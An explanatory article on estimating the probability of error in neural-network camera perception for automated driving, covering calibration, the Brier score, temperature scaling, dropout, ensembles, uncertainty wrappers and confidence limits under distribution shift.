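# Uncertainty estimation and distribution shift in camera perception for automated driving

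## What camera perception does and what it means for it to be uncertain

Camera perception in an automated driving system turns camera images into a description of the road: which signs apply, who and what is on the carriageway, where each object is, and which surface the car can drive on. Deep neural networks do much of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which developers adjust until the network's outputs for a set of example images agree with the images' labels. Developers don't have to write rules for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian, so the method can handle scenes too varied for such rules. However, nobody can assure that such a component will behave as expected in every case, as Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, a white paper from the German research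 institute Fraunhofer IESE.

Some outputs will therefore be wrong. Uncertainty estimation assigns each output a probability of being wrong, so that the vehicle can slow down, check another sensor or alert the driver. These estimates are based on images the developers already had. If images on the road differ from those because of fog, a faded sign or a scratched lens, which statisticians call distribution shift, the estimates may no longer be accurate.

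### Four tasks in one scene

A car is driving toward a school on a wet evening. A "speed limit 20" sign stands on the right. A pedestrian waits half hidden behind a parked van, a cyclist rides ahead, and a bus approaches in the other lane.

Sign classification starts from a small image that an earlier step has cropped around the sign. The network picks one class from a fixed list, and only one is correct. Object detection starts from the whole frame. The network has to find each pedestrian, cyclist, van and bus and give it a class, and the number of objects isn't fixed in advance. It also locates each object by putting a box around it, usually described by four numbers. These numbers are measurements, so they can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong. Segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, person or vehicle, which means about two million class decisions for a frame of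 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, covers detection and segmentation. It leaves out tasks with a single answer per image because a car in a city must classify and locate many objects at once. Much of the detailed work on guaranteed error probabilities, however, uses images cropped to a single traffic sign.

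The tasks also fail in different ways. A sign classifier can output the wrong class. A detector can miss a pedestrian, report one where there is only a shadow, label a cyclist as a pedestrian, or place a box half a metre off. The Lamarr Institute's introductory article *Uncertainty estimation* (2022) highlights the confusion of cyclists with pedestrians because cyclists move much faster. Segmentation can label part of a person as road. Engineers call each kind of error a failure mode, and a stated probability of error means little unless the failure mode is specified. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, accordingly define uncertainty as the probability *u* of a specific failure mode and certainty as 1 − *u*. In their sign experiments, the failure mode is that the output class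 differs from the class of the sign in the picture.

That choice is convenient but coarse. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) describe two frequent confusions in their tests of sign classifiers. One turned a limit of 20 into a limit of 70, which could make a car accelerate past a safe speed. The other turned a school crossing into a cycle crossing, which is fairly harmless because both signs warn the driver to look out. Gao, Wen and Machida rank failure modes by risk, *R = P × S*, the probability of the error times its severity. An estimate for "wrong class" gives a single *P* for all confusions together, but a car deciding whether to speed up would need the probability that the true limit is lower than the output.

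Missed objects are an even harder problem. A detector scores only the boxes it produces, so a pedestrian it misses has no score.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability of error

Networks do put a number on their own outputs. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw value per class, the logit $z_i$, and a formula named softmax turns the logits into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

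All the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the output, and its score is the confidence score.

If the sign by the school yields logits of 6 for "20", 3 for "70" and 1 for "30", softmax gives scores of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. Doubling every logit, for this image and all others, leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so the classifier gets the same images right and wrong, but the confidence score for this sign rises to 0.997. Halving the original logits instead lowers it to 0.77. At most one of these scores can match the classifier's actual chance of being right on images like this, and the softmax formula doesn't determine which. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that softmax scores obey the axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to match actual outcomes.

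Another problem is that softmax scores must sum to 1 over a fixed list of classes, even when the object in front of the camera belongs to none of them. Abrecht and colleagues say that, because of this "closed world" assumption, softmax values cannot be read as probabilities of being correct on an open road. They note that many detectors rely on these scores, for example when deleting duplicate boxes around one object.

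Networks often fail to give strange images low scores. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), inputs far from the training data can land in regions of the network's internal representation that yield confident outputs. Earlier work cited in that paper found very high scores on images no person could recognise.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier attaches 99% confidence to each of 100 outputs, about one of them should be wrong. For the edge of a box, uncertainty can be stated as an interval, and nine in ten of the 90% intervals should contain the true edge. Overconfidence means stating a lower probability of error than the observed error rate, and underconfidence is the reverse.

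Calibration is a property of sets of outputs. Kläs observes that one cannot check a single uncertainty estimate against the truth as one can a single output. If a network misreads a sign after estimating a 0.05 probability of error, the estimate may still have been correct, since the network should misread one in twenty such signs. A common summary of calibration over a set is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts outputs into bins by confidence score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin.

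The Brier score, which G. W. Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, covers more than calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - e_i)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the stated probability of error for image *i*, and $e_i$ is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. A lower score is better. For example, suppose an estimator has put 100 sign images into two groups.

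| Stated error probability | Images | Wrong outputs | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.094, which is not very informative on its own. Groß and colleagues use a standard decomposition from 1973, in which the score equals variance minus resolution plus unreliability.

Variance depends only on how often the classifier errs. With 12 errors in 100, it is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed error rates lie from the overall rate. A high value is good because it means the estimator has separated risky images from safe ones. Here it is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.12)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.12)² = 0.0196. Unreliability measures the gap between stated and observed rates within the groups. The large group contributes nothing and the small one contributes 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.40)² = 0.008. Variance minus resolution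 plus unreliability is 0.1056 − 0.0196 + 0.008 = 0.094.

An estimator could instead output the overall error rate, 0.12, for every image, which *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes as the naive approach. This estimator has perfect calibration on these images but no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1056. It is useless for deciding when to slow down, because a clear sign and a fogged one get the same number. The two-group estimator scores better, but it gives half the true risk for the 20 images that contain eight of the twelve errors. A lower Brier score can therefore come with dangerous overconfidence, and Groß and colleagues warn against reading the score in isolation. They report overconfidence separately, as the portion of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate. In this example, overconfidence accounts for the entire unreliability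 of 0.008.

Even if an estimated error probability of 0.20 is correct, the classifier would make eight or more errors in twenty images about 3% of the time. The Brier score also tends to rise when images get harder, even if the estimates remain well calibrated, because its variance term depends on the classifier's error rate. That term is 0.1056 at an error rate of 0.12 and 0.21 at an error rate of 0.30. Brier scores from clear and foggy images therefore can't be compared directly to judge the estimator.

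### Where the errors come from

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the data. When the van hides most of the pedestrian, or there is hardly any contrast in the evening light, the pixels fit more than one scene, and further training would not show which is correct. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The Lamarr Institute gives the example of a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival. The image may be sharp, but if the training data contained nothing like it, the network has to extrapolate. Training on similar examples would reduce this uncertainty.

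On the road, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often occur together. Mud on the lens removes information from the image, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. It also produces images of a kind that the training set may lack, which can add epistemic uncertainty. An engineer looking at a misread sign often cannot tell how much each contributed.

In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer proposed a more practical division based on what a developer can measure or monitor. Kläs describes it in his white paper as having three layers.

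Model fit covers the errors that remain when the images are good and the model is used in the setting it was built for. Developers measure it as an error rate on test images. Confusing school crossings with cycle crossings is an error of this kind if it happens with clear images.

Input quality (Kläs and Vollmer wrote "data quality") covers the additional errors that arise because the current image is worse than that, such as an image of the same school crossing sign in fog or through a steamed-up lens. A measurable property that drives such errors, like the amount of rain, is a quality factor. Kläs explains that a network may make poor use of these factors by itself because knowing that an image has low resolution does not help it recognise the object. Training therefore tends to discard this information, although it is needed to estimate the error probability. This is one argument for estimating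 uncertainty in a separate component outside the network, called an uncertainty wrapper.

Scope compliance concerns whether the model is being used in its target application scope, meaning the places, times and conditions its developers intended. A model tested on German signs is outside its scope on roads in the United States. A vehicle can check this in part by comparing its GPS position with the permitted region, as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests for sign recognition. Position alone is not enough, because a scope can also be limited in time. Kläs gives the example of a scope covering all valid signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017, so a car still driving in Germany could be outside that scope.

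The practical division now also appears in a specification from DIN, the German standards body. DIN SPEC 92005 (DIN, 2024) covers sources of uncertainty in its main text and aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in an informative annex. This support is not quite independent, because Fraunhofer IESE helped to write the specification and Kläs was deputy chairman of the group.

### Distribution shift

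A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Whether rain is a shift depends on what the training and calibration data contained. Groß and colleagues added simulated rain, darkness, haze and six other defects to their training, calibration and test images, so rain is an ordinary quality factor in their experiment. The same rain is a shift for a network trained only on images from dry summer days. Interpreting any experiment therefore requires knowing which conditions the estimator was trained and calibrated on.

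Weather and light are the most familiar case. They usually affect large parts of the image and change within minutes as well as with the seasons.

Wear or damage to the object can leave the rest of the picture flawless, so a check on overall image quality may not detect that a sign has faded, bent, or collected stickers and mud. The nine defects in the experiment by Groß and colleagues include dirt on the sign but no fading, bending or breakage.

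Dirt or damage on the camera travels with the car. Mud on the lens covers the same part of every frame until someone cleans it off, so it can obscure one object after another, whereas mud on a sign matters only until the car passes it. Abrecht and colleagues also mention that sensors degrade slowly as they age.

A new country or a new camera changes the data even in fine weather and with clean equipment. Abrecht and colleagues call this domain mismatch, and the term also covers differences in image processing and the use of synthetic training images. A manufacturer can cause a shift on an unchanged road by switching to another camera.

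Some objects are of a kind that was missing from the detector's training data. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian, according to Abrecht and colleagues. The harm from such an error depends on which classes are confused. In another of their examples, if a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop for a different sign with the same order, the car still stops.

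*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, and found that the newer models were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was underconfident enough to have an expected calibration error of 0.094 at 86.2% accuracy, compared with 0.038 at 81.8% for an older Vision Transformer. This differs from the usual account, in which networks start out overconfident and get worse under distribution shift. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes them as often overconfident.

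They then tested the models on artificially corrupted images and on two further sets of real photographs. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which made the older models more overconfident but offset the newer models' initial underconfidence. On one of the real sets, the newer models' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The improvement looks more like two errors partly cancelling than a network detecting a change in its input, and the size of the effect varied between models. None of the images were road scenes, and on four sets of medical images architecture type mattered more than model generation. A developer therefore cannot assume either pattern for a vehicle's camera without measuring it there.

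## Estimating uncertainty from inside the network

Because raw confidence scores can be too high or too low, researchers look for better estimates inside the network by rescaling the scores, running several versions of the network and comparing their outputs, training the last layer to produce something other than softmax scores, or measuring how unusual the network's internal representation of an image is. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) observes that methods which take uncertainty directly from the outputs mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data. Methods that vary the network's parameters approximate epistemic uncertainty, the gaps in what the network has learned, which is often the larger concern under distribution shift.

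### Softmax confidence with temperature scaling

The cheapest correction divides every logit by a single number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced this as a calibration method. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes its parameters, runs it on labelled images held back from training and picks the *T* that minimises the average of −ln *q* for the correct class. This quantity is only 0.11 when the correct class scores 0.9 but 4.6 when it scores 0.01, so confident errors push *T* upward. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, as in the earlier example of the sign by the school, so it lowers the confidence score without changing the accuracy.

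Finding *T* takes a fraction of a second, and applying it in the vehicle adds only one division per class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, scaling cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. On ImageNet, it cut the error of a 152-layer network from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible variant that fits a whole matrix instead of one number raised the CIFAR-100 error to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-back images.

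Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. Suppose a sign classifier with a fitted temperature has an average confidence of 95% on clear images and gets 95% of them right. In fog, its accuracy drops to 70%, but its average confidence drops only to 88%. A higher temperature would close this gap, but the developer had no foggy images to fit it on. Using that higher temperature everywhere would make the classifier underconfident on clear images.

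### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique. At every training step the software sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The computer then processes the same image *K* times, each time with a different random set of values at zero, and averages the softmax scores:

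$$\bar p_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_i^{(k)}$$

The scores should hardly change from pass to pass for a familiar image, and they should vary for an unfamiliar one. The theoretical argument is Bayesian. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian network would average over all of them, weighting each by its probability given the data. That calculation is intractable for a large network, so Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with random zeros, on the assumption that they produce roughly the same spread of outputs.

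The method needs no extra storage for parameters, but it multiplies the computation by *K*. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark by Google researchers, used 128 passes per photograph. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) found that 10 to 20 passes already gave good results. Even at 20 passes per image, a camera that delivers 30 frames a second requires 600 passes a second.

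All the passes share one set of trained parameters, so their outputs may vary too little. Henne and colleagues saw almost no variation with VGG16, a fairly large network, on any of their three datasets, and adding more dropout layers didn't help. They suspect the network had learned redundant paths to the same output. Where that happens, the passes will also give similar outputs on images the network gets wrong.

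### Deep ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. Developers train each network on the same data from different random starting values, then average the networks' softmax scores, as in Monte Carlo dropout. The members should reach different solutions that agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. An ensemble of *M* members needs *M* times the computation and storage of a single network, although the members can run in parallel. In a detector, the software also has to match the members' boxes before averaging their outputs.

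Suppose three ensemble members classify a speed limit sign that could be "20", "30" or "70". In one case all three give the same scores, and in another their scores differ.

| Case | Member | "20" | "30" | "70" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A, B and C, each | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.898 |
| Disagreement | A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| Disagreement | B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 |
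| Disagreement | C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.639 |
| Disagreement | Average of A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.898 |

Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has a score of 1. With three classes, it reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all the scores are equal. For scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the output is "20" with a confidence score of 0.60, and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.898.

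To find the part due to disagreement, one subtracts the average entropy of the individual members from the entropy of the average prediction:

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

When the members agree, *D* is 0.898 − 0.898 = 0. When they disagree, their average entropy is (0.394 + 0.613 + 0.639) / 3 = 0.549, and *D* is 0.898 − 0.549 = 0.349. Researchers usually interpret *D* as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average entropy as aleatoric. In the agreement case, the image may be blurred, and a sharper frame a moment later may resolve the doubt. Training on similar images would probably have helped in the disagreement case. Neither number is a probability of error, so a developer still has to check on labelled images how often the ensemble errs at a given entropy.

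Members can also all make the same mistake. Suppose a strip of dark tape makes the 2 on a "20" sign look like a 7, and the training data contained nothing like it. All three members might then give "70" a score of 0.95, "20" a score of 0.03 and "30" a score of 0.02. The entropy is only 0.232 and *D* is zero, so this dangerous error looks safer than either case in the table. Using different starting values does little to prevent such errors, because all the members have the same gap in their training data.

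### Evidential networks and learned confidence

An evidential network needs only one pass. Its last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$ for each class instead of softmax scores. For *K* classes, the class probabilities and the share of missing evidence *v* are

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i + 1), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{e_i + 1}{S}, \qquad v = \frac{K}{S}$$

The values $e_i + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If a network finds no evidence for any of three classes, *S* is 3, each class gets a probability of one third and *v* is 1. If it finds nine units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still one third, but *S* is 30 and *v* is 0.1. Softmax scores would be the same in both cases, although the network lacks evidence in the first and has conflicting evidence in the second. Corbière (2022),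 in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written partly at the car supplier Valeo, builds on this distinction to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar images with a single measure.

The training procedure has to teach the network how much evidence to produce. Henne and colleagues used a loss of the following form for each image, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

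$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[(y_i - \hat p_i)^2 + \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{S+1}\right]$$

The squared term penalises wrong probabilities. The fraction shrinks as *S* grows, so producing more evidence for classes the network gets right lowers the loss. Since the loss covers only training images, it does not constrain the amount of evidence for objects absent from them. The method assumes that this evidence will be low. It can also fail on ordinary data. Henne and colleagues left it out of their traffic sign results because neither of their two networks performed reasonably well with it.

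A related approach gives the network a separate confidence output *c* between 0 and 1. Training replaces the network's scores *p* with *cp* + (1 − *c*)*y*, where *y* is the correct answer. A low *c* therefore makes the task easier, but a penalty proportional to −ln *c* discourages low values. Corbière instead trains an auxiliary model to predict the softmax score of the correct class, which is unknown in use. Both methods need only one pass through the main network, but they can learn only from the kinds of error in their training data.

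### Distance from the training data

Before it computes the logits, a network converts an image into a long list of numbers, its features. Images that the network processes in a similar way have similar features. The developer stores the features of the training images, and the vehicle measures how far a new image lies from its *k* nearest neighbours among them:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert h(x) - h(x_j)\rVert$$

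Here *h(x)* stands for the features of the new image and $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the nearest training images. A distance is not a probability either, so it needs a further conversion. Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses distances at several layers of the network to choose a separate temperature for each image. In simple form, with weights *w* fitted on validation images,

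$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, d_l(x)$$

An image far from the training data gets a higher temperature and therefore a lower confidence score. The network runs only once, but the vehicle has to store the features and search through them for every image. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process reduces this storage and search because it compares the image with a limited number of reference points.

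All such methods rely on the assumption that a greater distance means a higher risk of error. This assumption can fail in both directions. An unusual background may place a readable sign far from the training images, while a "20" sign altered with a little tape to resemble a "70" may lie close to the stored images of real "70" signs, so its distance can be small even though the reading is wrong. Kläs's point that training tends to discard information about image quality also applies here, because dirt that does not affect the features cannot increase the distance.

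### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of several of these methods under distribution shift. For images, they trained convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of artificial corruption, including blur and fog, at five intensities. The table gives the median expected calibration error across these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

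| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped considerably under mild shift and much less under strong shift. On CIFAR-10, dropout matched the ensemble at the median, but the ensemble did better in the harder conditions. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper quartile was lower than temperature scaling's median.

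To test whether the ensemble did better only because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks, with and without dropout. This didn't improve accuracy or calibration under medium to strong shift. Five networks were enough to achieve most of the ensemble's gain. Every method got worse as the shift increased, and the ranking of methods varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight did best, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

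### What later comparisons changed

The 2019 image results come from older convolutional networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. On the corrupted ImageNet images, calibration deteriorated more slowly for two newer designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, both before and after temperature scaling. For some families, calibration declined so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem.

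Minderer and colleagues also qualified a conclusion of the 2019 benchmark, in which Ovadia and colleagues had found that better calibration on familiar images usually doesn't carry over to shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on the shifted sets. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty with largely the same networks, while Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. A better fitted temperature may therefore reveal little about performance in fog, even if a better architecture helps there. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

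Artificial corruption may also be a poor substitute for real change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by training 420 models for eight tasks, none of which involved driving. The tasks had real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue samples or wildlife photographs from new places.

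Their most surprising result was that temperature scaling worked better under shift when they added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the temperature. Adding a number equal to about 10% of the normal calibration set worked well. The scores for single networks under shift improved on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a recent method designed specifically for distribution shift. So part of the weakness comes from the choice of calibration images rather than the formula. The unrelated pictures probably force the temperature up, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. A car that drives mostly in familiar conditions would face this drawback most of the time.

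Density-aware calibration substantially improved calibration for mammograms from a different scanner, worsened it for some combinations on tissue images, and had little effect on three other tasks.

Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging worked better under shift than fitting one temperature for the average. The texture pictures, which helped single networks, often made ensembles worse. The best results overall came from ensembles whose members started from foundation models, which other developers had already trained on very large image collections.

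It is not entirely clear how much that prior training helps. Minderer and colleagues increased the amount of pretraining data 300-fold for one family of models and found no consistent effect on calibration. However, they compared pretrained models with each other on familiar images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, including under shift. Whether a model has had broad pretraining may matter more than how much it has had.

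A temperature fitted on clear images may not correct calibration on degraded ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of foundation models for satellite images, one set of pretrained models had an expected calibration error of 0.400 under severe artificial cloud, and 0.403 after such a temperature was applied. An ensemble helped only partly. Its members were "probes", small classifiers that use the features of a pretrained network, so they may have disagreed less than fully separate networks would. A Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but in the 2019 benchmark a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 did not outperform the less computationally demanding methods that randomise only the last layer.

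*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new method that had a lower calibration error than most of its competitors at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The corruptions were the same artificial kinds that researchers used in 2019, and the method's developers ran the comparison themselves. Given how earlier specialised methods performed on real shifts, this is weak evidence that the method would work well for a camera on the road.

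Comparisons also depend on how researchers carry them out. Minderer and colleagues showed that changing the number of bins in the expected calibration error could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. The 2026 review also recommends comparing methods using equal amounts of computation, because much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from training several networks.

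### Confident errors and needless rejections

A vehicle must decide from the uncertainty estimate whether to use the network's output or fall back on something safer. Henne and colleagues therefore set a confidence threshold and count four outcomes.

| | Confidence above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | 850 | 90 |
| Output wrong | 10 | 50 |

The remaining error rate is the share of all images whose outputs are wrong but above the threshold, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. These errors are the dangerous ones because the vehicle acts on them. The remaining accuracy rate is the share whose outputs are correct and above the threshold, here 85%. The system needlessly rejects the 90 correct outputs below the threshold. A system could reduce its remaining error rate to zero by rejecting everything, so both rates are needed to judge it.

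Henne and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes, and plotted the remaining error rate against the remaining accuracy rate for every threshold. Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off overall. On CIFAR-10, developers could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if they accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. On traffic signs, plain softmax confidence came surprisingly close to Monte Carlo dropout and learned confidence, although the other methods could reach lower error rates. Henne and colleagues attribute the good softmax result to their small six-layer network, since the larger VGG16 gave much less useful softmax scores on CIFAR-10. The learned confidence results came from VGG16, so they aren't directly comparable with the softmax results from the smaller network.

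All the test images came from the ordinary test sets, without any distribution shift. In fog or with a dirty lens, the same threshold could let through far more errors, so a developer would have to measure both rates again in those conditions.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good trade-off between the two rates. Minderer and colleagues compared a model whose classification error was 0.08 lower with one whose expected calibration error was 0.009 lower. When the models could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate one had the lower total penalty at rejection rates up to 70%. A fixed penalty is a simplification for driving, where a needless emergency stop on a motorway is far more dangerous than needlessly slowing down outside a school.

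## Guarantees from outside the network: uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction

A network's own uncertainty estimates carry no guarantee, so a developer still has to count errors on labelled images. Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction derive statistical guarantees for new images from such counts. An uncertainty wrapper puts an upper limit on the probability that the network's answer is wrong. Conformal prediction replaces the answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Both methods treat the network as a black box, so a developer can add them to a trained network without retraining it. Both also require calibration images that represent the images on the road, and a distribution shift violates this requirement.

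### How a wrapper groups situations

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper, with traffic sign recognition as the example. The wrapper receives quality factors such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A rain sensor can measure rain directly, or a separate neural network can estimate it from the image. The network's output can also serve as a factor, because some classes are harder to recognise than others. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* applies wrappers to networks that classify blood cells. There, adding the network's output as a factor lowered the Brier score for one cell type from 0.00311 to below 0.0029.

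A decision tree then groups situations in which the network has similar error rates. Groß and colleagues built theirs with CART, a standard algorithm that tries many yes-or-no splits and keeps the one that most reduces the Gini impurity. For a group in which the network errs at rate *e*, the impurity is 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is zero if the network is always right or always wrong.

Suppose a network misreads 100 of 1,000 sign images, so the Gini impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.180. Splitting by heavy rain yields 200 rainy images with 60 errors and 800 others with 40 errors. Their impurities are 0.420 and 0.095, and the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.420 + 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.160. Splitting by morning and afternoon might yield 55 and 45 errors in two groups of 500, which leaves the impurity at almost 0.180. The algorithm therefore splits by rain and repeats the procedure within each group. The rain split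 lowers the impurity by 0.020, and half of that drop, 0.010, equals the resolution of an estimator that uses these two groups. Choosing splits by Gini impurity therefore amounts to choosing them by resolution.

The final groups are the leaves of the tree. An engineer can follow the path to any leaf and check whether it makes sense, for example whether heavy rain and a dirty lens lead to a high error rate. A distance between two long lists of features is harder to check in this way.

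### From an error count to an upper limit

The error rates in the training data are unsuitable as estimates because the algorithm chose splits where the errors in that data differed, and some of the difference is chance. The training images may also contain an unrealistic mix of conditions. Groß and colleagues trained with each image defect at low, medium and high intensity, but drew the conditions for their calibration images from weather records and street locations in Germany. They passed the calibration images down the finished tree, pruned it until every leaf held at least 200 of them, and counted the errors in each leaf.

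A leaf with no errors in 200 images does not prove that the network never errs there. The wrapper therefore uses an upper confidence limit, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the count. If the true error rate is *u* and the images are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* images is $(1-u)^n$. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is the value of *u* at which this probability falls to 0.001:

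$$(1-u)^n = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.001^{1/n}$$

For 200 images, *u* is 1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 0.034, or 3.4%. For 1,000 images it is 0.69%. If the network made *k* errors, the limit is the *u* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 0.001:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j} = 0.001$$

With two errors in 200 images, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is 5.5%.

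This calculation gives the one-sided exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit. Statisticians have several other ways to calculate a limit for a proportion, and the wrapper papers do not specify which one to use. Kläs and Sembach cite a 2001 review of the alternatives by Brown, Cai and DasGupta, along with a software package that offers several. Groß and colleagues state their 99.9% confidence level but not the type of interval. The choice matters most in the leaves a vehicle would rely on, where errors are rare. The table shows one-sided 99.9% limits for a leaf without errors.

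| Interval | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 3.4% | 0.69% |
| Wilson | 4.6% | 0.95% |

The normal approximation is unsuitable because it would give an upper limit of zero on the network's error rate after a single correct image. The exact limit holds with at least its stated confidence if the images are independent.

For a leaf without errors, the exact limit is roughly 6.9 divided by the number of images. A limit of one error in a million would require about 6.9 million calibration images in that leaf, all read correctly. A tree with more leaves separates easy from difficult situations more finely, but each leaf then has fewer images and a higher limit.

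The 99.9% means that if developers collected many calibration sets in the same way, at most one in a thousand would give a limit below that leaf's true error rate. It does not describe the particular sign in front of the car. Groß and colleagues allowed trees up to eight levels deep, which can have 256 leaves. If each leaf had an independent 0.1% chance of a limit that is too low, the chance of at least one such leaf would be about 23%.

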